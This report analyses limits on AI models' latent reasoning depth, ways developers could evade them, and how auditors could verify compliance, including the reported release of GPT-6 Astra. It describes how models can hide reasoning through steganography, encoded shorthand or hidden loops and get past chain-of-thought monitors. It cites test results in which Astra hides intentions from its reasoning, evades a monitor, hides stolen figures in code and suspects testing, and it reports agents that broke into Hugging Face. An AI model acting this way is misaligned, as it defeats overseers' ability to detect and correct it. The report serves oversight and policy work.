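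If a developer lets the training signal pass back through a sampled token, that point no longer counts as readable. The researchers state this consequence separately because it is such a likely way for text to lose its meaning. In ordinary training, the sampled token blocks the signal that tells earlier layers how to adjust, so training cannot directly reshape a word into whatever vector would be most useful to later computation.

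### A worked example

For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (the length of the vector at each position), S is the context length in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from long sums. Each layer has four sums whose length is roughly proportional to d and one sum over the context. The 17 covers the remaining steps.

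In a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the whole model has a depth of 5,160. Doubling the hidden size would add only 240 and doubling the context would add 60, far less than repeating the layers would add.

| Version of the 60-layer model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| One pass for each token | 5,160 |
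| Whole stack looped three times | 15,480 |
| Whole stack looped four times | 20,640 |
| 1,000 latent steps | 5,160,000 |

A full-bandwidth transformer of this size would also reach a depth of about 5.2 million after writing 1,000 tokens, even if every token were plain English, because an unreadable path runs alongside the text. By contrast, an ordinary model has the same depth after a million tokens of reasoning as in one pass at that context length.

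Among open models that write out their chain of thought, Redwood Research found none above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The latent version of the example is at about 300 times the open-model maximum. A rule can therefore separate today's text-based models from extended latent reasoning without a very accurate count.

Accuracy matters more when a model is close to a limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted a depth of 4,490 by hand for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, while their automatic calculator gave 5,728. Redwood's researchers got 1,954 because they allowed more complicated elementary operations and combined more steps. Each figure is a valid upper bound under its own rules, but the highest is almost three times the lowest. A contract that required a depth below 5,000 without naming a method would leave the parties to argue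 over whether this model complied.

A depth limit would not necessarily stop developers from building larger models. In mixture-of-experts models, each token uses only some of the weights, so a developer can add weights without adding layers. The automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for one such model with 91 billion weights and 11,268 for an ordinary Gemma model with about 12 billion. The comparison somewhat favors the larger model because the researchers used a context of only 512 tokens for it, but most of the gap comes from the architecture.

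### Ways around a depth limit

A model can satisfy Redwood Research's definition even if nobody can understand what it writes. If reinforcement learning slowly turns the chain of thought into a private shorthand, the tokens still count as readable because they began with human meanings. A model also still meets the definition if its developer penalizes long reasoning so heavily that it stops writing useful steps, or trains it to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps. The researchers accepted this gap so that developers could apply the definition before training. Schulz calls this kind of problem encoded reasoning, as distinct from neuralese, and divides it into linguistic drift, steganography (hiding a message inside innocent text) and alien reasoning, none of which a depth limit prevents.

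Requiring the text to look like clear English would close part of the gap, but it would also reward developers for training their models to produce convincing English, whether or not it was honest. A better test is to rewrite the reasoning as the model works and check whether the model still performs as well. For example, if the text contains a 20-digit number with no obvious source, the test could replace it with a different one. A model that had been using the number as a code would then do worse.

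The rewriting has to be frequent, or the model could finish a stretch of hidden reasoning between rewrites and state only the result in ordinary words. Frequent rewriting takes a lot of compute, and it could still miss a model that used a code only on rare, high-stakes occasions. It also can only be tested on a trained model, so it belongs in an outcome rule.

A developer might also try to pass internal states off as text. Redwood Research considers a model that converts its final vector into a long block of words, converts the words back into nearly the same vector, and feeds that into the next step. Every step passes through English, but the condition against treating tokens as another kind of data excludes this design because the developer trained the model to use the words only to reconstruct a vector. Somebody who saw only the finished transcripts might not be able to tell, so applying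 this part of the rule requires knowing how the developer trained the model.

Limits on the number of loops can also fail when a looped design saves memory by overwriting earlier loops' results with later ones. Suppose a model loops ten times for each token but has only five storage slots. Loop six overwrites the result of loop one, and the first loop for the next token can then read what loop six produced. Each token can extend the unwritten chain by about five loops, so the chain keeps growing with the length of the text. A limit of ten loops per token would allow this growth, but a depth limit measured over the whole answer would not.

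Depth is a poor measure of what groups of agents can do together. If 500 copies of the 60-layer model each spend one pass on a problem and send their internal states to another copy, which uses them in one more pass, the longest chain is two passes, a depth of 10,320. But the group has done 501 passes of computation, and no monitor could read the states the agents sent. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes the same weakness when agents share parts of their stored vectors.

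A separate limit would apply to the total computation in any group of models that exchange information without readable text. A simpler rule would require agents to communicate only in text. Redwood Research thinks this rule is worth keeping even if developers build deeply recurrent models, because those models might be very easy to connect through their internal states.

A developer could get around a rule for released products through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The developer could build a powerful opaque model, keep it inside the company, and use its answers and written reasoning to train a shallow model for sale. The shallow model would comply, but it might have learned skills that it could not have developed under monitoring. The ability to hide messages in its own chain of thought would be especially worrying. Redwood Research's definition permits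 distillation, which is a normal training method, but its researchers want companies to disclose when they distill from models with high depth.

Whether an opaque model's text counts as human-understandable material depends on how the model was trained. The text can still count if the model learned to predict text at the same time as it learned to pass vectors forward. If the developer added the vectors later, as with Coconut, that training may have changed the text without any constraint to preserve its human meaning. A commitment could avoid this dispute by applying the depth limit to every large general-purpose model a developer trains, including those it never sells. A weaker version would allow internal research models but forbid using their output to train other models.

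Counts can also be misleadingly high. The open Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each of which twice runs a routine that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, for 12,200 in all. The routine takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so the model could not be planning there. Redwood Research calls the high count a flaw in its definition of depth. Leaving the routine out shortens the longest path by only a quarter, presumably because other long paths run alongside it.

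The researchers suggest granting an exception in such cases, which a company could justify by disclosing how much computation the routine uses and how many learned weights it contains. An exception seems reasonable for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but less clearly so for Kimi-K3, whose method of carrying information through the text gives it more depth than an ordinary model of its size. The researchers consider this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from extra layers. Someone other than the developer requesting an exception would need to decide whether to grant it.

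### Choosing a number

If developers agreed to stay below 17,000, the highest count among open models that reason in text, the 60-layer model could loop its layers three times but not four. Without looping, it could keep getting deeper for about six years before reaching the limit, based on Redwood Research's estimate that depth in ordinary models would increase by about 22% a year if training compute kept growing fivefold annually. But some closed models may already exceed 17,000, and their developers would be unlikely to agree to a rule they were breaking.

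OpenAI's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 suggests a relative limit, but GPT-4's design is secret, so outsiders can't convert it into a depth. Redwood's researchers also point out that OpenAI's later models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and still fit the statement. A multiple of a named open model's depth would be clearer, provided both depths were counted the same way.

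Fabien Roger set a much looser threshold in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. Under it, a system no longer relies primarily on text if information can pass through more than 100,000 serial operations without being expressed mostly in words or pieces of words. Roger counts about 400 operations in one pass through GPT-3, so, as *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out, the model could loop 250 times without exceeding the threshold. Under Redwood's formula, the 96-layer model has a depth of about 8,000, so it could loop only 12 times.

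The researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks limits of this size offer little protection. He asked specialists in circuit complexity and reported that they agreed a depth limit has to be very low to rule out much, and that a limit in the hundreds, apparently counted in layers, would be a "fake bound". A limit low enough to meet this objection might exclude the models that developers already sell.

The available measurements do not identify a safe level in between. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a study in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without written reasoning, but the experiments had several confounding factors. It also cites a back-of-the-envelope estimate that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors would take six to eight times as many layers. Extra loops probably add less than extra layers. The post's own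 guess is that twice GPT-4's depth would not let a model devise a robust scheme for faking the records of its tool use, but that ten or twenty times might.

Since looping is a matter of degree, a commitment could use two thresholds, counted by Redwood's method, and connect them to the outcome rule. Models below 17,000 would need only the ordinary monitoring tests. Models between 17,000 and 100,000 would have to pass stricter sabotage tests before the developer could use them, even internally. Developers would agree not to train general-purpose models above 100,000. The 60-layer model would reach the lower threshold at four loops and the upper one at 20, while 1,000 latent steps would put it far above both. The exact figures are arbitrary, but raising or lowering either by half would still prohibit extended latent reasoning.

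The limit would also have to cover settings that a developer could easily switch on later. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's paper, worried that Astra might have a loop setting that OpenAI was keeping low but could easily raise. Researchers trained Huginn, an experimental looped model, with an average of 32 loops and very rarely with 64, yet the finished model could use 64 effectively. If a commitment counted only the loops in current use, a developer could train a model like this, sell it with two loops, and raise the number when a rival pulled ahead.

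## How compliance could be checked

OpenAI has not fully confirmed that GPT-6 Astra loops its layers, and nobody can count loops by reading a model's answers. Most of the evidence of whether a developer has kept a promise is inside the company, in the design, the training code, the raw reasoning and the list of models its own staff use. A checker has to learn enough from this evidence to judge compliance without exposing what rivals would most like to copy. Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures that could support a voluntary pledge, a national rule or an international agreement, and urge governments to build the infrastructure before any such policy needs it.

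A single inspection would not be enough, because a model can change between its first design and its release.

| Stage | What the checker examines | Who checks, and with what access | What a cheat could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Design, training recipe, depth | Outside evaluator with design documents, or with a depth figure and engineers to question | A second project, or later changes |
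| During training | Code, logs, rewards | Evaluator working inside the company; employees who report problems | Work that very few people know about |
| After training | Raw reasoning, ability without it, the developer's test results | Government institute or outside testers with the finished model | Use of a different model |
| In use | Logged replies, run again on the declared model | Evaluator on a secure machine with the weights and logs | Models missing from the declared list |

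### Before training

A checker with full access would read the design documents and run a depth calculator on the model's code. The checker would also search the training recipe for anything the commitment forbids, such as a path that carries vectors from one token to the next. The developer would then record a hash of the code and recipe, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. The checker could compare fingerprints later to tell whether the developer had trained the model it described.

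Developers are wary of this much access. Anthropic has said that it would generally seek to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such information is at high risk of leaking by accident (reported in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

Redwood Research argues that an outside evaluator could verify a model's depth without seeing the architecture. The company would publish its counting method and the depths that method gives for open models, whose designs anyone can inspect. If it used a shortcut to lower its own count, it would have to apply the same shortcut to the open models. The evaluator would then interview employees, who could also report privately that the company's figure was false. An interviewer could ask how many layers run one after another, whether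 that number can change, and whether anything besides text passes from one step to the next, all without knowing how a layer works. If engineers interviewed separately gave different answers, the evaluator would have reason to ask for more information.

A rival could learn something about a model's design even from a single depth figure. The 60-layer model in the earlier example has a depth of 15,480 when it loops three times. A rival who knew its context length and guessed its hidden size to within a factor of two could work out that each token passes through roughly 170 to 190 layers, but not whether the model had 60 layers and three loops or 180 layers and none. Redwood Research suggests reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's, and rounding that multiple would give away less.

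Interviews depend on the knowledge and honesty of the people interviewed, so Redwood Research says only that interviews could be sufficient. Interviews also cannot cover changes engineers make after the evaluator has left.

### During training

A checker needs records from the whole training run, including every change to the code, because a developer can add a hidden path late in the run. Wang and colleagues did this with the full-bandwidth transformer, so an inspector who visited in the first half of its training would have found nothing unusual. The reward code shows whether the developer penalized long reasoning or particular wording. A list of the models whose output went into the training data would show whether the new model learned from one that exceeds the depth limit.

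The checker could also test whether the records are genuine. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds. The checker could start from one copy, repeat a short stretch of training with the logged data and code, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the checker would choose a few stretches at random.

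Records matter even when everybody is honest. While OpenAI's staff were unaware that they were accidentally grading the chain of thought, interviews could not have revealed it, but a search of the reward code might have.

Testing a finished model reveals little about how it was trained. OpenAI states in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it is fairly confident that no significant direct grading pressure acted on Astra's chain of thought. It is also quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the model's greater control over what it writes there. Both statements may be right, but outsiders cannot confirm them by testing Astra. Davies and Bearman observe that outsiders often cannot verify whether training put pressure on the chain of thought, and that the commercial sensitivity of training methods makes developers much less likely to disclose this information.

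An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, could look at the code. Davies and Bearman recommend using embedded evaluators or an independent verification organization to check what developers currently report about themselves. An embedded evaluator can also follow up on things that no formal request would have covered, such as a large computing job that matches no declared model. But embedded evaluators depend on the company for access and may come to see things as their colleagues do. An agreement could require them to report publicly, without technical details, whenever the company refused or withdrew access.

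Employees may know things that are not in the records. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people know about a secret latent design and each has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given quarter. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that quarter is about 78%. If only five people know, it is about 14%. The first figure is probably too high because colleagues influence one another, but the comparison shows why a company that wanted to cheat would tell as few people as possible.

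OpenAI now encrypts Astra's saved copies and restricts access to them more tightly. This makes the model harder to steal, but it probably also means fewer people could notice a forbidden setting. Employees with access need to know what the commitment forbids, and their contracts must allow them to discuss trade secrets with the evaluator.

### After training: access to raw reasoning

Once a model exists, outsiders can check whether it still writes out its reasoning and whether they can follow it, but they need more access than customers get. The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra as stating that, in AISI's tests, the user interface did not consistently provide summaries of the reasoning, and that up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Even a complete set of summaries could leave out a phrase that would have alerted a careful reader.

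Davies and Bearman report that the companies in a pilot risk assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shared internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said that it may let evaluators read raw reasoning to help them work out the limits of a model's latent capabilities, if that access is proportionate to a specific purpose.

Outside testers often have little time. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when it measured how often Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about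 its alignment, because the model often suspected a test and the evaluation was short. A commitment not to let monitorability decline would also have to guarantee testers access to the reasoning of earlier models, because they could not measure a decline without it.

AISI had a dispute with OpenAI over how it could analyze reasoning it had already received. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The choice of model matters because an agent can produce far more text than people have time to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one frontier agent to monitor another.

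AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. In the exercise where the monitor missed more violations when it also read the full reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra was monitoring GPT-6 Astra. Giving the same transcripts to another company's model would have helped show whether using two models from the same company was part of the problem. If every company insisted on using its own model as the monitor, comparisons between companies would also be less reliable, because a difference in scores might come from the monitors rather than the models being tested.

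OpenAI may have wanted to keep raw reasoning off the servers of rivals, who could use it to train their own models. That would be a reasonable concern, but the restriction also excluded open models that AISI could have run on its own computers, where no rival would have seen the text. An access agreement should let the checker choose its own tools, provided the developer's material stays on machines the checker controls.

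### After training: what the model can do without writing

A model that does more reasoning internally should perform better when testers forbid it to write out its reasoning. But ordinary progress also raises scores on this test, so a high score alone does not show that a developer broke an architecture rule.

Redwood Research therefore proposes comparing the gain in no-CoT capability with the gain in overall capability. Suppose, with invented scores, that earlier models gained one point on no-CoT tests for every two points they gained overall. If a new model gains six points overall, the trend predicts a gain of three on no-CoT tests. A gain of twice that would give the checker good reason to ask what had changed in the design. A company could also estimate how much a particular change contributes, and Redwood Research wants third parties to verify such estimates.

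The tasks have to prevent the model from writing out its reasoning anywhere, including in the final answer or in a command to a tool. OpenAI found that Astra's gain in no-CoT capability extended to tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, which rules out reasoning written elsewhere as the explanation for the gain. Testers also need to know that the model is performing as well as it can. Redwood Research would first train it extensively on similar tasks, because a model that has never practiced answering immediately may look weaker than it is.

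Outsiders cannot do this through an ordinary account. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers the setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, and the extra training requires even more access. The company would have to provide both the setting and the access needed for training.

The trend could become misleading if all the leading developers started looping their layers and each year's models joined the baseline, because unusually high no-CoT scores would soon look normal. A commitment could prevent this by keeping the baseline fixed to models whose designs the checkers already know. Even then, a result above the trend would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove a breach, because new training data could also have caused the jump. And a developer could keep no-CoT scores on trend while breaking a different rule, such as one against rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads.

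### After training: repeating the developer's tests

Two teams can run the same tests on the same model and get different results, depending on how they compare it with other models. When OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, Astra was much harder to monitor through its chain of thought. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer, and on several tests it largely closed. Both comparisons are legitimate, because the first better reflects what happens when a user chooses a setting and the second helps show whether the text has become less informative. A developer with a monitorability target to meet would naturally prefer the second, since it can show a smaller gap.

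Smaller choices matter too. For one group of tests, OpenAI did not report results that contained fewer than three positive cases. It used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and attributed part of the difference between the two models on some tests to the monitor's mistakes. AISI has to make similar choices. In one experiment, it excluded runs in which a model refused to act, which made up 64% of Claude Mythos 5.2's runs, according to 凤凰网.

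A commitment should fix the monitor, the reasoning effort and the rules for excluding cases before anyone sees the results. The checker should have some tests that the developer has never seen, since a developer that knows all the tests can train for them. Redwood Research wants third parties to see the developer's unredacted results, judge whether the developer has described them accurately, and run their own experiments.

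The checker must also know which model it has tested. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. Both choices had good reasons, but the results may not apply to the product that customers receive. If the checker records a hash of the weights it tested, it can later check whether the company released the same weights.

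### In use: running logged replies again

Matching weights do not prove that the company uses them as it has declared. It might add loops for difficult requests or send those requests to another model. A checker can detect this by testing whether the declared model would have produced a sample of past replies.

The developer declares the weights, the code and settings such as the number of loops. For each reply, it logs the full input, all the reasoning and output tokens, and the random seed. The seed is the starting value from which the computer generates the random numbers used to draw each token, so anyone who has it can repeat the draw. The checker later picks some replies, loads the declared model on a secure machine and feeds in the logged text. At each position, the checker calculates which token the model would have drawn and compares it with the token in the log.

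The three-layer toy model from the beginning must write "22" before it can reach 35. Suppose the developer has declared this model but secretly loops it twice, and the log contains only the question and "35". When the checker runs the declared model on the question, the model computes only 22 in its single pass, and nothing in that pass makes "35" a likely output. The mismatch shows that something other than the declared model produced the answer.

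The same method can reveal vectors missing from the log. A checker can run an ordinary transformer on all the logged tokens in parallel, because only text passes from its top layer back to the bottom, and the checker already has the text. If the original model had also received a vector from the previous step, the declared model would lack that information and its predictions would differ from the log. Processing the tokens in parallel is also much faster than generating them one at a time, so checking a small sample takes little time.

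Re-running replies proves only that the declared model produced the logged text. The replies will still match if the model's approved code contains a forbidden path, if the model learned from a secret opaque model, or if its reasoning is misleading. Re-running replies therefore cannot replace the earlier checks on design and training.

### Numerical noise and error rates

Even an honest developer's replies will not always match exactly. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. In a real system, the order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the system is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks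 when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the reply may then be completely different.

Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. They gave a large open model the same request 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different replies. After they rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of simultaneous requests, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change made the model slower. A test that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with their improved version. A developer might accept that slowdown for audited traffic but would probably resist it for all traffic.

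A checker can instead tolerate small differences. Because it feeds in the logged text at every position, one changed token does not disrupt the rest of the comparison. *DiFR*, a November 2025 paper by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, used this approach to measure how far each logged token was from the one that a trusted copy of the model would have drawn with the same seed. The paper tested the method on a model whose weights were stored at 4-bit precision, as a provider might secretly do to save money. With 300 tokens of output, the method separated altered from unaltered replies with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 would mean that every altered reply scored as more suspicious than every unaltered one. A version that also stored compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activity needed only two tokens.

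In 2025, Roy Rinberg and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a thief smuggles a model's weights out of a company by hiding them in the model's ordinary replies. On an open model with 30 billion weights, their detector cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

These results are encouraging, since running a different architecture is usually a bigger change than storing the same weights less precisely. But they do not establish an error rate for detecting extra loops. A developer might declare two loops and use eight only on hard requests, or repeat only some of the layers. Both versions of the model would probably choose the same word most of the time, so the evidence would be in a few difficult steps and could be hidden by an average over the whole reply. The checker should examine the largest mismatches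 as well as the average, and sample plenty of replies that are long or used a lot of compute. If the model decides how often to loop, the developer also has to declare the maximum.

The logs need checking too, since the developer creates them. The checker could send requests through ordinary customer accounts, keep the answers, and later ask for the matching logs. A developer that could not tell these requests from real ones would have to log every request accurately. The checker would also not need to see customers' private conversations.

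### How many replies to check

If a fraction v of replies break the rule and the checker recognizes a violation with probability s, then n randomly chosen replies reveal at least one with probability

1 − (1 − v × s)ⁿ

As an invented example, suppose a developer secretly uses extra loops for one reply in 1,000, and the checker recognizes 90% of these when it re-runs them. A single check will almost certainly find nothing. The chance of finding a violation is 59% with 1,000 checks and 99% with 5,000. If the extra loops are concentrated in the requests that use the most compute and affect one in 50 of those replies, about 165 checks of those requests give a 95% chance of finding a violation.

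More checks also produce more false alarms. If the test wrongly flags one honest reply in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 honest replies has a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The checker should therefore respond to a flag by testing similar replies, since a real violation would keep appearing and numerical noise usually would not.

The formula applies only to models from which the checker can draw samples. If the violation is in a model that the developer never declared, v is zero in the checker's sample and the chance of detection remains zero however many replies it examines. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model breaking the rule is on the declared list:

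| Replies checked each quarter | Chance of detection if the model is on the list | Overall chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 30% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 30% |

This limits how much sampling can strengthen a penalty. In the earlier example of a secret switch worth $200 million a quarter, a loss of slightly over $200 million would deter the developer if the chance of detection is 99%. At 30%, the loss has to be about $670 million, and checking ten times as many replies hardly changes that. The checker would do better to spend the money on finding undeclared models.

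### Models that never leave the company

A company can keep its most capable model solely for its own research, in which case no customer would have a copy of the model's replies. Redwood Research wants checks to cover every general-purpose internal model, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It argues that prototypes matter partly because a company can abandon an unmonitorable design more easily early in development.

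This definition moves with the state of the art, so it would not become outdated as a fixed limit on training compute might. But someone has to measure the capability of a model that the company may not want to disclose. Redwood Research suggests reviews about every six months, with an extra one when a new method greatly increases the depth of a near-frontier model. Without the extra review, a company could train, use and retire a model between scheduled reviews, but even the extra review depends on the company disclosing that the model exists.

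An embedded evaluator could compare the declared models with the company's computing records. Cloud providers may be able to confirm the company's total chip use. If training and running the declared models accounts for only 70% of that total, the evaluator can ask what the rest was for. Much of it will be legitimate experiments, and a small secret project could be hard to distinguish from them. Employees remain important because they may recognize a model listed in the records under a harmless name.

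Even when a company declares an internal model, its monitoring may not cover everything the model does. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's internal work that involves tools. Davies and Bearman also cite METR tests that found weaknesses in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring. A checker should therefore compare the monitoring records with the full list of jobs to find any unmonitored work.

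### Trade secrets and unreadable text

A checker with more access could leak more. Developers worry that competitors could train models on their raw reasoning, and the reasoning may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. For the most sensitive material, the checker could work on the developer's premises and take away only agreed results, such as a rounded depth or the number of mismatched replies.

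Publication raises the same problem. Redwood Research proposes letting third parties see everything relevant and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. But a developer that controls the redactions can also remove unfavorable findings. The agreement could let the developer redact design details but never the conclusion about whether it complied. 凤凰网 reports that AISI has published results for a model code-named DERWENT without disclosing who made it. Such results are useful for tracking trends, but outsiders can't use them to hold a particular company to its promise.

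Outside testing can also create risks. AISI acknowledges that one recent incident of unintended model behavior happened during its own tests. A checker that asks for powerful models with their safeguards turned off needs containment at least as strong as the developer's.

Full access to the reasoning is of limited use if the checker can't understand it. The Stack reports that the British minister Kanishka Narayan described Astra's raw reasoning as "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". According to Davies and Bearman, when OpenAI published examples from another case of misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language interpretations next to the original text. These help readers, but a checker that relies on them is trusting the company it is supposed to check.

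Davies and Bearman propose rating legibility from 0 for unintelligible text to 4 for text that is easy to follow, based on whether a person who speaks the user's language can follow the reasoning without help. A language model would assign the ratings after researchers calibrated it against human judgments. Calibration matters because a language model may understand shorthand that people cannot, and so rate it too highly. The score does not measure whether the reasoning is faithful.

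When a passage is disputed, the checker could ask several people to explain it independently, without seeing the developer's explanation. If their explanations differ, or if they cannot tell what the model is about to do, the developer should have to show that the passage is readable. Otherwise a developer could meet its duty to hand over the reasoning by supplying thousands of pages that only its own staff and models could interpret.

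## Voluntary norms and disclosure, and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders cannot demand a developer's logs, reward code or raw reasoning unless a contract or law grants them access. Without one, developers follow voluntary norms and choose what to publish. Korbak and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, proposed such norms in a July 2025 position paper. They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each new model, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author. Little more than a year later, Pachocki defended a model that OpenAI itself had found harder to monitor.

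In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended similar norms to the whole industry. It asked developers to publish monitorability evaluations and to treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It also asked them, "all else equal", not to train the chain of thought to look nice, and to prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning. This preference would last until researchers could learn as much by inspecting a model's internal states.

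The Forum chose not to recommend publishing raw reasoning, because developers would have a reason to tidy it up for a public audience. Under these norms, the public sees a developer's test results but not the reasoning text behind them.

### What "all else equal" permits

Read literally, the phrase makes readability a tie-breaker. If two designs cost the same and perform equally well, the developer should choose the one that reasons in text. If the opaque design is even 1% cheaper, all else is no longer equal and the norm doesn't apply. On this reading, the norm is least needed in the cases it covers, because the developer gives up nothing by following it.

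The Forum probably meant something stronger, since it calls the harm to monitoring a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning. It also says, as an example, that a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. That example covers the easy case, where the gain is small and the loss is large. The Forum does not say what to do when both are moderate or both are large.

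It adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, process supervision, in which trainers reward individual steps of reasoning, might make a model safer but its text less trustworthy. This example weighs one kind of safety against another, but the wording doesn't rule out commercial reasons. A developer also doesn't have to tell anyone that it has made an exception.

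A looped model could comply with the norm even on a fairly strict reading. It still needs text for reasoning longer than its loops allow, so it arguably belongs to the family of architectures that the Forum prefers. The critics who accused OpenAI of crossing a line in September 2026 were relying on an understanding among researchers that was much stricter than the written norm.

### Three days in September

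On September 1, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used recurrent depth. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique and that the model's reasoning should remain legible. OpenAI denied that it was moving to neuralese. The same day, it announced that it would deploy Astra with additional monitoring of the chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* called this promise vague.

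Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the technique endangered a taboo that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked to establish, and that regulation might be needed to stop a race to the bottom.

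Pachocki replied on September 2. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement: "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting." He then gave the comparison with GPT-4's depth. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said that it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture. He added that OpenAI could strengthen it and that doing so was a core goal of the company's research.

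OpenAI released Astra the next day to a limited set of organizations. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The system card came out the same day as the release, so the public learned how far monitorability had fallen only after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

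### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought compared with previous models. Most of the decrease came from Astra more often producing short or empty chains of thought, which left out evidence that a monitor needed. On two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when researchers compared reasoning of the same length. In those cases, something in the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought justified them as if it had reached them independently.

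| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about its own reasoning text, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such an instruction in a separate test (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor that reads the reasoning, when the model is told to evade it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
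| More serious misbehavior flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |

The first two rows concern what OpenAI calls controllability. In one test, researchers asked a trivia question and told each model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about a sunlit wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol kept discussing the question. A model with this much control could keep an intention out of its chain of thought if it could carry out the task without writing about it.

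AISI's release-day figures for work without written reasoning differ somewhat from the 40 and 6 minutes it later published, but both pairs show a large jump. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a separate test, which used a prompt to stop Astra from reasoning and checked that it had used no reasoning tokens. In that test, Astra's limit was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with almost nine times in AISI's release-day figures. Astra's limit is clearly higher, but how much higher is uncertain.

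Other results were more reassuring. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while doing ordinary programming. Each problem took Astra at least 1,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work. Astra apparently couldn't hide long reasoning inside innocent text. Its actions were also easier to monitor than those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it hid things more crudely. In one test, Astra hid stolen figures in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used tricks such as acrostics.

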